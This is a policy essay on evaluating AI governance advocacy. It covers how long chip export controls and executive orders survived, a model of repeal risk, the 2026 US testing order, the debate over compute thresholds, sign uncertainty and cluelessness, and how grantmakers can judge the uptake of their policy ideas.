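Export controls on advanced chips lasted longer. Ansari describes American rules from October 2022 and October 2023 that restricted sales to China of chips above set performance levels and of the equipment to make them. Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, helped design the policy, and Semafor called him one of its key architects, according to the Washington Examiner. As with the 2023 order, his link to a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded doesn't show that the policy depended on the grants.

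In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with the "diffusion rule". It divided countries into three groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. The export control on weights was close to an idea on Muehlhauser's 2023 list that Biden's executive order had left out, so a tally of uptake at that point would have counted another success for the funder's list.

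That success lasted four months and never bound anyone. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Washington Examiner reports that the Trump administration "rescinded the rule restricting chip exports" without naming the rule, which could suggest that all of the controls had gone. The older restrictions on China stayed, but the administration later weakened them by deciding to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips (discussed in a Lawfare podcast), which are far more powerful than the 2023 rule would normally have allowed.

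Export law was also used in ways that nobody had advertised in 2022. De Mooy writes that in the summer of 2026 the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days. The legal power behind the chip rules had outlasted Biden's threshold, and a different administration used it for its own purposes. Advocates who help create a lasting legal power should expect people they disagree with to hold it one day.

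### Patashnik on why reforms last

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, ask funders to judge advocates partly by whether they have a plausible plan for protecting what they have won. They cite the idea of policy durability from the political scientist Eric Patashnik, who studied what happens to major American reforms after Congress passes them. They give airline deregulation and tradable permits for sulphur dioxide as examples of reforms that lasted, and the Tax Reform Act of 1986 as one that unravelled.

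In Patashnik's account, a reform lasts when it changes who has a stake in politics and what they have invested. Airline deregulation let new airlines enter the market, and the older ones rebuilt their networks around hubs, so going back would have cost both groups money. Congress also abolished the board that had set fares, so no agency was ready to start setting them again. The tax reform lowered rates and closed loopholes, but the benefit was spread thinly over millions of taxpayers who never organised to defend it. The people who wanted loopholes were still organised, and the committees that could grant loopholes kept their powers.

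The sulphur example is weaker now because court rulings and new regulations made the permits almost worthless soon after Teles and Schmitt wrote. But emissions continued to fall, so a policy's effect can outlast the policy, for instance when power stations have already installed equipment that removes sulphur.

Patashnik's account fits the AI cases fairly well:

| Policy | Age when Trump returned | Who had a reason to defend it | What happened |
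|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 | Almost 15 months | Safety groups, but hardly any companies | Revoked the same day |
| US AI Safety Institute | Over 14 months | Its staff, and developers who wanted one contact for testing | Renamed twice, given a new mandate, stopped publishing |
| Chip controls on China | 27 months | Supporters of a hard line on China in both parties, and some AI companies | Kept, then loosened |
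| Diffusion rule | One week | Few companies, as none yet had to comply | Rescinded |

The reporting duty gave nobody a new source of income. Developers had spent little to comply with it and would have lost almost nothing when it ended. By contrast, OpenAI asked policymakers in 2026 to give the testing centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press, and Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration to defend the chip controls. The two companies had opposing interests on many other matters, but each gained something from the policy it supported.

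There are only four cases, and other explanations fit them about as well. Revoking an executive order is easier than closing an agency, and fear of China would probably have protected the chip controls without any new constituency. Patashnik's account is more useful as a set of questions to ask when a policy is adopted. In October 2023, a funder could have asked which organisations would lose money or authority if the reporting duty disappeared, and the lack of a good answer would have been a warning.

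### The chance that a policy survives

A simple model shows how much repeal can matter. Let *h* be the chance that a government repeals a policy in any given year, and suppose it stays constant. Then

chance of surviving *T* years = (1 − *h*)^*T*.

At 15% a year, the chance of lasting five years is 0.85^5, or about 44%.

| Yearly chance of repeal | Still in force after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
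|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 15% | 72% | 44% | 20% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 3% |

Repeal does less damage to a policy that brings the same benefit every year than to one that is useful only later, because the early benefits still count. If the chance of repeal is 15% a year, a ban on lead paint would deliver, on average, about 63% of its planned benefit over five years and about 46% over ten. A reporting duty that is useful only when dangerous models arrive has a 44% chance of still being in force if they arrive in the fifth year, and a 20% chance if they arrive in the tenth.

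The model also implies that bringing a policy forward helps only if the danger comes after the law passes and before a similar law would have existed anyway. Suppose a campaign wins a reporting duty in 2023 that would otherwise have come in 2028, and the first dangerous AI models arrive in 2027. With a 15% chance of repeal each year, the duty has a 52% chance of still being in force when they arrive. If they arrive in 2029 instead, the campaign has achieved almost nothing, however durable the duty was, because a similar law would probably have been in place by then.

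A constant *h* is unrealistic for executive orders. A president rarely revokes his own orders, so nearly all the risk comes when the other party takes over. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other party has a 50% chance of winning each presidential election and would revoke a disputed order 70% of the time. The order then has a 35% chance of ending at the next inauguration and almost none before it. If the president signs the order at the start of a term, that is equivalent to a constant risk of about 10% a year. Biden signed his AI order less than fifteen months before the next inauguration, which left very little time to build a business or an agency around it.

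Some policies are also more likely to be repealed than others, so a policy's survival is evidence that it will last. If half of all new AI policies face a 5% yearly chance of repeal and the other half face 40%, about 43% will last five years, close to the result if every policy faced 15%. But 91% of those survivors will be from the lower-risk half, so 30% of the original group will last ten years, compared with 20% at the uniform rate. An evaluator should therefore give more weight to a policy that has survived a change of government than to one that has existed for the same length of time without facing one.

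The formula can help value a grant for defending an existing policy. Cutting the yearly chance of repeal from 15% to 10% raises the chance of surviving five years from 44% to 59%. For a policy needed only in the fifth year, that is worth as much as raising the chance of adoption by a third. Founders Pledge made such a grant in 2026, giving $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and communications to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. It argued that defending them would cost far less than rebuilding them. That is plausible, but Founders Pledge did not estimate how likely the government was to dismantle them or how much the grant would change that likelihood.

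### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, less than seventeen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed his own order on testing the most advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In April, Anthropic had announced that it would first give Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software, to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences. In *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI*, an interview with Tews, the law professor Frazier said the order built on this "Mythos moment". The law firm Crowell & Moring reached a similar view in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

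The two presidents' orders both try to tell the government about powerful models before the public gets them, but they do it very differently:

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models it covers | Those above a published compute threshold | Those above a classified threshold of ability in cyberattacks |
| What developers do | Report to the Commerce Department | Give the government access, if they choose |
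| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Who decides which models qualify | The Secretary of Commerce | The director of the National Security Agency |

Under the 2026 order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". Just Security objects to press reports that described this as a 30-day review before public release, because a model could stay with the government and those partners indefinitely. The order also rules out using its provisions to create a licensing system. NIST, which houses the testing centre, is only consulted on the design of the process. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the National Security Agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

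Officials finalised the testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that they had still not published it in September. By then the government was already reviewing models informally, and De Mooy counts about 100 organisations approved for early access, with no published criteria for choosing them. A funded group that had campaigned for public reporting would find little of its proposal in this system.

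### Whether the government would have acted anyway

Founders Pledge argues from the 2026 order that "sufficiently capable models force a government response whatever the politics", and that the only open question is whether the response is adequate. If that is right, the government would have been testing models in 2026 even without the 2023 order. The 2023 order would then be valuable only if it made the response better or faster.

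The events of that spring offer some support. The administration wrote a testing policy within weeks of Mythos, although it had promised not to burden the industry with regulation. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement wanted it to make testing mandatory, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Hardly any of these people got their views from Biden's executive order.

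But the order nearly didn't happen. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing. One source told reporters that the order was "just something doomers wanted". The Washington Times (2026) reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it.

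The version that Trump signed twelve days later cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). So a few people with access to the president could delay the response and change its terms, even if they couldn't prevent it for long. Capable models may make some response very likely within a few years, but the timing is still uncertain, and a delay of a few months could be serious if a model can already break into computer networks.

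Founders Pledge also has a stake in this argument. It was asking donors to fund better government testing, which is easier to justify if governments are certain to test. The same premise weakens the case for past grants meant to persuade governments to act at all.

If the 2023 policy influenced events in 2026, it most likely did so through the institute. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that the May draft would have extended the centre's existing agreements with developers, largely by adding a way to coordinate them. So when Mythos appeared, the government already had people who knew how to test such a model, and companies were used to letting them. If a new team would have needed six more months to become equally prepared, the earlier policy brought competent testing forward by six months. The credit would belong to whoever was necessary for the institute, not to the people who proposed the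 compute threshold.

The idea may have come from a different source. Before the order, Frazier and Dean Ball, a former adviser in Trump's White House, had called in Lawfare for a period in which the government could "kick the tires" of a new model. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that the testing provision is similar. Given Ball's contacts, officials could plausibly have taken the idea from that article or already discussed it with him.

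The text of the 2026 order gives little help in choosing between these explanations. It doesn't name Biden's order, uses no compute threshold, and mentions the previous administration only to complain about its "bureaucratic constraints". That is weak evidence against influence, because Trump's staff had political reasons not to cite Biden's order even if they drew on it. Biden's order may also have made the later one weaker, if the clause ruling out licensing was included because opponents of Biden's approach feared its return.

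Internal records would be much more informative. An early draft that borrowed definitions from the 2023 order, or a memo that proposed building on the institute's agreements, would be direct evidence of influence on the later order's form. Calendars and emails could show whether the centre's staff tested Mythos before officials began drafting, and whether their results persuaded anyone. A memo that rejected mandatory reporting because Biden had tried it would support the less welcome explanation. On speed, the most useful comparison would be with a government that had no testing body when Mythos came out. If it arranged comparable tests just as quickly, the American institute's head start made little difference.

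## How would one know whether an adopted policy lowers the risk?

In a 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser asked whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would make a catastrophe more or less likely. Regulation might make developers there more careful, but it might also push development towards countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperating. He had the same doubt about faster AI progress, which could ease political conflict through economic growth or leave too little time to develop safeguards. He called the problem "sign uncertainty" because nobody knew whether achieving such a goal would have a positive or negative effect.

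A grant that fails costs the funder its money, but a grant that promotes a harmful policy also does damage. Muehlhauser compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. The second has the same chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

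0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units,

at $50,000 each. The second grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it buys half as much. Muehlhauser wrote that he met this problem more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as technical research on AI alignment.

Uncertainty about which policies would help affected what Open Philanthropy funded. Its early grants supported research into which goals were worth pursuing, including at GovAI, as well as scholarships, careers advice and expert advice for governments. It also funded some advocacy for goals it had come to think beneficial, such as better methods for ensuring that advanced systems are safe. But Muehlhauser's list of 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 includes no campaign for a particular law. By 2023 he was publicly suggesting licences for large computing clusters. He had apparently become more confident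 about some rules, although he still called his ideas tentative. Compute thresholds are a good test of that confidence because several governments have now adopted or considered them.

### The case for a compute threshold

Heim and Koessler, who were both at GovAI, defend training compute mainly as a practical measure. A company that plans to use tens of thousands of chips already estimates the computation to budget for it, so it can tell a regulator the figure before training starts. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. Cheating is also difficult, and harder than adjusting a score on a particular benchmark, because with the same methods a smaller training run generally produces a weaker model.

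Compute also separates large developers from small ones. Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute for a final training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and for 10^26 operations about $70 million. At those prices, a university laboratory is unlikely to reach either threshold by accident.

They accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more danger. Each of these relationships is loose, so the one between compute and risk is looser still. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a correlation of 0.8 and that compute affects risk only through this chain. The correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and differences in compute would account for only about a quarter of the differences in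 risk.

For this reason, Heim and Koessler would use a threshold only as a first filter. A model above it would get closer attention, and tests of what the model can do would determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant triggers a full risk assessment. They also think that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, and that most rules on AI shouldn't depend on compute at all, since a biased hiring system, for example, can harm people however little computing went into it.

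### Hooker's objections

The best-known critique is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab. She called the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and pointed out that no government that had adopted 10^25 or 10^26 had explained its choice of number. Researchers are also poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so nobody could say whether either number was right. Some risks, such as toxic text and leaks of private training data, do grow with model size, but they appear far below both thresholds.

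Her main evidence was that small models increasingly beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. The parameter counts exaggerate the difference in compute, because Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb, Falcon took about five times as much compute. Both models were also trained with well below 10^25 FLOP. The example does show that better data and methods can outweigh a fivefold difference in compute. The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten, so a fivefold difference covers most of the distance between them on the logarithmic scale that researchers normally use.

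Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that the leading language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. Both claims can be true. A threshold may identify the most capable current models, where new dangers are likely to appear first, and still be a poor guide to which of two older models is more dangerous. But as methods improve, a dangerous ability that first appears above the threshold will probably become available below it within a few years.

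Hooker proposed a threshold that would move each year with the range of new models, combined with an index of several risk measures. A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. It could also end scrutiny of a model because its competitors had grown, even if the model was as dangerous as before.

### Inference and other ways around the threshold

Since late 2024, developers have improved results by using more computation during inference, when a model answers a question. "Reasoning" models do this by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cited estimates that a tenfold increase in inference can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training, although the gains often level off after a few hundredfold increase or more. He warned that this could undermine rules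 based on training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that neither the European nor the American threshold regime placed any duty on inference.

In the most detailed reply, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models on a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens of inference, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. He estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to match the larger one, but his two token counts imply about 14 times. Whichever ratio is right, models with more training did better at every level of inference, and adding inference eventually stopped helping. He wrote the analysis as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which itself proposes compute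 thresholds, so critics may want to repeat it.

Ansari suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 by using more inference. At Ruiloba Portilla's higher rate, this would take about 630 times as much inference, if the gains continued that far. That would be too expensive for a popular chatbot. But Ord notes that somebody seeking help with a biological weapon may need only a few good answers, and that person might be willing to pay for them. So inference weakens a training compute threshold most against the kind of misuse that worries many of the threshold's supporters.

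Developers can also use inference to generate training data, by having one model work through many problems at length and training another on its solutions. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on one group of tests fell about 73-fold a year, which would make such data much cheaper. The EU Act's recitals include compute used to generate synthetic data in the training compute that developers should count, so the Act at least partly covers this route.

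Training after the main run has also become more important. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended not counting its compute, partly because it usually added about 1% to a model's total and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew. In 2025, according to reports that Ord cites, xAI used roughly as much compute for this later stage of Grok 4 as for the main run, so a regulator who followed their advice would have missed about half the total.

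Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined how a company could stay below a compute threshold. One option is distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train each model, both runs are below a threshold of 10^25 but their total is above it, and the law is unclear on whether to add them. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend assuming that such reuse can save up to a factor of ten in compute. They would also count fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model, once it uses more than 15% of the original run's compute. These changes would close some gaps but make the threshold harder to calculate, and ease of calculation was one of the main arguments for it.

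### How many models are above each threshold

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year because computing gets cheaper and training runs get larger. The research group Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The newest were from mid-2025, so the number has risen since. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had central estimates above 10^26 FLOP. Grok-3's was 4.6 × 10^26, and Epoch called its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

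Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would exceed each compute threshold, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) made a separate forecast to 2028.

| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | About 20 | None known | Count by Pistillo and Villalobos, from Epoch's data |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 | Epoch's estimates |
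| Start of 2027 | No figure | About 30 | Epoch's forecast |
| End of 2028 | 165 | 81 | Median in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |
| Start of 2030 | No figure | More than 200 | Epoch's forecast |

The forecasts are very uncertain. For the start of 2027, Epoch forecast about 10 models above 10^26 in its cautious scenario and about 80 in its aggressive one. For the end of 2028, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25. The two forecasts also count models differently, so the table shows the direction of change better than its speed.

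In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's compute threshold within months. Experts and some EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Heim and Koessler explain why it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better methods let developers reach a dangerous level of ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a lower threshold would cover even more models that pose little danger, and regulators have limited staff.

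A donor who helped get the training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations into the EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, may have supported a rule that was sensible then but poor by 2027, even though nobody changed its text. Whether the threshold lowers the risk depends partly on whether officials keep it up to date.

### How a safety rule could raise the risk

Muehlhauser's original worry was that rules would shift development to less careful places. Even a small shift can outweigh a rule's benefit. Suppose that careful developers build 80% of advanced models, with one unit of risk per percentage point, and careless developers build the other 20%, with three units per point. The total is 140 units. A rule that cuts the careful developers' risk by a fifth would lower the total to 124 if no development moved. But each percentage point that moves to careless developers adds 2.2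 units, so the rule raises total risk if more than about seven points move.

Those numbers are invented, and the real shift may be close to zero. Epoch's list includes four Chinese models, so developers outside the United States and Europe could already work at this scale, but the list is not evidence that Western rules helped them. The EU rules cover any company that sells models in the EU, so a company could not avoid them by moving an office abroad. Other countries may also adopt a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos note that influential Chinese scholars have proposed one for China's AI law. Better evidence of harm would be a developer that moved a training run, or lost customers to a less careful rival, because of the rule.

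Development can also shift to smaller training runs in the same country. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued that thresholds give companies another reason to use less compute. If companies found ways to build equally dangerous models below the threshold, regulators would see less than before. But compute is expensive, so companies already have a strong reason to use it efficiently, and avoiding a report probably adds little incentive. A threshold that triggered a ban or a costly audit would add much more.

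Rules can also entrench large firms. A compliance cost of $1 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion, but 10% for one that earns $10 million. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence (2024)* argues that compute is useful to regulators, but warns that some compute-based rules could centralise control over AI. A few dominant companies might be better able to resist regulation or misuse their power.

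Heim and Koessler reply that small companies can't afford to cross a high threshold. That protection weakens with time, because the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $19 million in 2028. California's SB 53 deals with this through its revenue test. It is also unclear whether entrenchment raises the risk of a catastrophe. Regulators can supervise three companies more easily than thirty, and fewer rivals might mean less pressure to release models early.

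Another possible harm is false assurance, which Governor Newsom gave as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. Officials or customers might assume that any model below the threshold is safe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts he then appointed, notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides developers sharply. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP differs little from one trained with 1.1 × 10^25, but EU law presumes systemic risk only in the second. Companies above the threshold may also treat a completed test as proof of safety, even when the test was easy to pass.

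The usual reply is that a filter doesn't certify the models it lets through. The EU Act reflects this, since the Commission can also apply the rule to a model below the threshold. False assurance raises the risk only if someone acts less carefully than they would have without the rule. An evaluator could look for a company that stopped testing its smaller models after the law passed, or a buyer that accepted a model because it was below the threshold.

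Finally, a weak rule may crowd out a better one. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* says that thresholds could divert people who work on AI safety from more immediate risks. Cohere develops models and had an interest in the outcome, but Hooker also describes a severe shortage of technical staff in government. If an agency has ten specialists and six of them check training reports, only four can investigate systems that are already causing harm.

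Crowding out isn't inevitable, because a new duty can justify hiring more staff. The EU adopted both a threshold and rules on AI's use in hiring, policing and other areas. A law that forbids alternatives is a clearer danger. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress combined a federal threshold with limits on what states could require. If the federal duties had turned out to be weak, the states could not have replaced them. An organised backlash could also block later rules, as some critics say happened after SB 1047.

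### The expected value of a policy with an uncertain sign

A simple formula shows how much these harms matter. Suppose a policy has probability *p* of helping, by an amount *B*, and otherwise does an amount of harm *H*. Then

expected value = *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*.

If the probability *p* that the policy helps is 0.6 and the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit *B*, the expected value is 0.6*B* − 0.4*B*, or 0.2*B*. If the possible harm is one and a half times the benefit, the expected value is 0.6*B* − 0.4 × 1.5*B*, which is zero.

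| Size of possible harm | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = 0.5*B* | 0.25*B* | 0.40*B* | 0.63*B* |
| *H* = *B* | 0 | 0.20*B* | 0.50*B* |
| *H* = 1.5*B* | −0.25*B* | 0 | 0.38*B* |
| *H* = 2*B* | −0.50*B* | −0.20*B* | 0.25*B* |

The policy's expected benefit equals its expected harm when *p* = *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*). If the harm would be twice the benefit, the chance that the policy helps must be above two thirds, so a person who thinks a law will probably help can still have good reason to oppose it.

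A grant's expected value is the policy's expected value multiplied by the attribution, meaning how much the grant raised the policy's chance of passing. Suppose new evidence raises the estimated attribution from 10 percentage points to 50. With *p* at 0.6 and *H* equal to *B*, the grant's value rises from 0.02*B* to 0.10*B*. But if *H* is 2*B*, the same evidence changes the grant from a loss of 0.02*B* to a loss of 0.10*B*. A memo proving that a think tank wrote the threshold would increase the think tank's responsibility for the result, good or bad, but would not change *p*.

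The formula also helps explain why a funder would pay for research before advocacy. With *p* at 0.6 and *H* equal to *B*, backing the policy immediately is worth 0.2*B*. If a study could reliably show whether the policy would help, the funder would back it 60% of the time and drop it otherwise, for an expected value of 0.6*B*. The study would therefore be worth up to 0.4*B*, twice the value of backing the policy immediately. No real study is that reliable, and a funder that waits for a study may miss its chance to influence the law.

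### Simple and complex cluelessness

The formula requires a number for *p*, and it isn't obvious that anyone can give one. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished two ways of being ignorant about an action's distant effects.

In simple cluelessness, an action has enormous unforeseeable consequences, but there is no reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. For example, helping someone across a road slightly delays the traffic. This changes when people get home, which children they conceive and, eventually, who lives centuries later. One of those people might be a tyrant, but refusing to help is just as likely to produce one. These possibilities cancel out, so a person can reasonably decide based on the effects they can foresee.

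In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect an action to have better effects than the alternative and specific reasons to expect worse ones, but no clear way to weigh them. Greaves discussed donations that save lives in poor countries. Saving lives may change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good for the distant future and that it would be bad. Not knowing which arguments are stronger doesn't mean that they cancel out.

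Every law involves some simple cluelessness. For example, a hearing on compute thresholds changes when some people get home, and a funder can ignore that effect. Whether the threshold shifts work to careless developers is a different kind of question, because there is an identifiable mechanism by which it could and an identifiable argument against it. Uncertainty about whether an AI policy raises or lowers the risk is therefore mostly complex cluelessness, at least for strict rules with large effects on competition. A funder can't dismiss it by saying that all actions have unknown consequences.

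Some philosophers would represent this state as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. If a funder can justify only that *p* lies between 0.4 and 0.7, and *H* equals *B*, the expected value lies between −0.2*B* and 0.4*B*. A funder who insists on a best guess could use the midpoint, which gives 0.1*B*, and go ahead, while one who sees no reason to favor the midpoint would conclude that the sign is unknown. Further evidence about the policy might narrow the range enough for both to agree.

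### Reporting and testing

One response to complex cluelessness is to prefer measures that look useful on many views. A reporting duty is a good candidate. People who think a catastrophe is near want the government to know about the largest models. Those who think the danger is exaggerated should also want evidence, since it could show that stricter rules are unnecessary. If the duty proves pointless, a government can end it without much loss.

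The same threshold could instead trigger a far stricter rule. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Ruiloba Portilla was a fellow, has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. All 33 models on Epoch's list used at least ten times that much. Such a ban could have an immense benefit if the institute is right about the danger, but the world would lose much of what advanced AI could offer if it is wrong. Both *B* and *H* are much larger than for a report, so mistakes about *p* would do far more harm. An evaluator should therefore estimate the sign of each duty's net effect separately, even when several duties share the same FLOP threshold.

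Reporting and testing can still do harm. A government database of training plans and security measures would attract spies. Testers might discover a dangerous use of a model and fail to keep it secret, and a badly designed test could make an unsafe model seem safe. These harms are probably smaller than those of a ban, and agencies can reduce some of them with better security. The case that reporting and testing have positive expected value is therefore stronger, although nobody has shown that the value is large.

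### Evidence from compliance

Compliance could provide evidence about *p*, but so far little of it is public. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice and are implementing it. Its AI Office has received information from providers and held technical discussions with them to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. This is the regulator's own account. It shows that companies are communicating with the Office, which is necessary, but they could do so without making any model safer. The Biden administration did not publish the reports it received under its 2023 order.

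More detailed records would help to distinguish a useful rule from a harmful one:

| What an evaluator might find | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| A required test found a serious weakness, and the company fixed it before release | The rule prevented some harm |
| Companies sent in documents that they had already written | The rule changed little |
| Companies stopped testing models just below the threshold | The rule created false assurance |
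| A training run moved to a country with weaker rules | The rule shifted development |
| Small developers left the market and cited the cost | The rule entrenched large firms |

Some findings should change an evaluator's mind much more than others. Suppose *p* starts at 0.6, so the odds that the policy helps are 1.5 to 1. If most companies sign the code, and the evaluator would expect this 90% of the time under a helpful policy and 80% of the time under a harmful one, the odds rise only to about 1.7 and *p* to about 0.63. If instead a required test leads a company to fix a serious weakness, and this is three times as likely under a helpful policy as under a harmful one, the odds rise to 4.5 and *p* to about 0.82. These likelihoods are invented, and the evaluator would still have to weigh the fix against any harm elsewhere.

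Evaluators also need to know what companies would have done without the law. For example, Founders Pledge reported that Gemini improved after FAR.AI's test, but the improvement followed a voluntary disclosure, so it is evidence for the value of outside testing rather than of a compute threshold.

The sharp boundary that critics dislike could help show whether the law changes what developers do. Models just above and just below 10^25 FLOP should pose similar risks, but only those above it automatically face the extra duties. If developers test and protect the models just above the line much more thoroughly, the law is a likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. An unusual cluster of models just below the line would suggest that companies were keeping their training runs small to escape the rules.

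Outsiders currently lack good enough data for such a study. Epoch's compute estimates from benchmark scores are wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and Epoch could not tell which side of the threshold another 22 models were on. There may also be too few models near the threshold, and if a company applies the same safety procedures to all its models, comparing them would not show the law's effect. The AI Office could get better data, since it can require developers to provide exact compute figures. It could then let independent researchers compare those figures with each company's testing and security records, without publishing the details.

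## How should a grantmaker use uptake as evidence?

A grant usually ends long before anyone can tell whether a law has changed the risk. When the funded group asks for a renewal, the grantmaker may know little more than that the group's idea appeared in a bill and that some officials speak well of it. The best-known advice for this situation comes from a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review by the political scientist Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official. They called advocacy evaluation "a form of trained judgment" and compared a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who works from patchy official figures, talks to insiders she only partly trusts, and sometimes learns as much from lies as from the truth.

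### Health reform and cap and trade

Their main example is a pair of American campaigns with opposite results. After health reformers failed in the early 1990s, they and their donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, media work and coalitions. Think tanks and advocacy groups gave presidential candidates a workable plan, and foundations paid for meetings that brought in small businesses, which could otherwise have blocked it. By 2007 donors had set aside tens of millions of dollars for grassroots campaigns aimed at key legislators. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act in 2010.

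Supporters of cap and trade, a system of tradable limits on carbon emissions, campaigned on a similar scale. They united a wide range of environmental groups behind one policy, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference in outcome might be mainly "dumb luck", though they acknowledged that the health reformers may have been more skilful.

Two campaigns are too few to show how much luck mattered. The policies also differed: a cap on carbon raises energy costs for many voters, while health reform offered many of them insurance. But the comparison illustrates the risk of judging strategy by results. A funder who did so would have copied the health campaign and dropped the climate one, even if the decisions behind both were equally sensible.

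Teles was blunter in *A shield not a sword* (2023), an interview with both men by the consultancy Firetail. He compared advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which advocates need to have a bullet loaded when their moment comes, but chance mostly determines when that is. He said people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success" because a group with a terrible strategy can still see its bill pass.

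### Portfolios and organisations

Teles and Schmitt advise funders to make many different bets and judge the return on all of them together, over the longest period they can manage. Open Philanthropy defended a similar approach in 2016 as "hits-based giving". By this reasoning, a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of achieving nothing is as good as one that is certain to prevent 500.

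Averaging across grants helps less in policy work than this suggests. Suppose a funder makes ten grants, each for a different law, and each grant raises its law's chance of passing from 20% to 28%. On average, 2.8 laws would pass instead of two. Three or more would pass about 56% of the time, but that would happen 32% of the time even if the grants had no effect. With a hundred grants, the averages would be 28 laws with the grants' effect and 20 without it, which are usually far enough apart to distinguish. But hardly any funder has a hundred separate laws to promote, and one election could defeat many of them at once. The funder also has to guess how likely each law was to pass without the grant.

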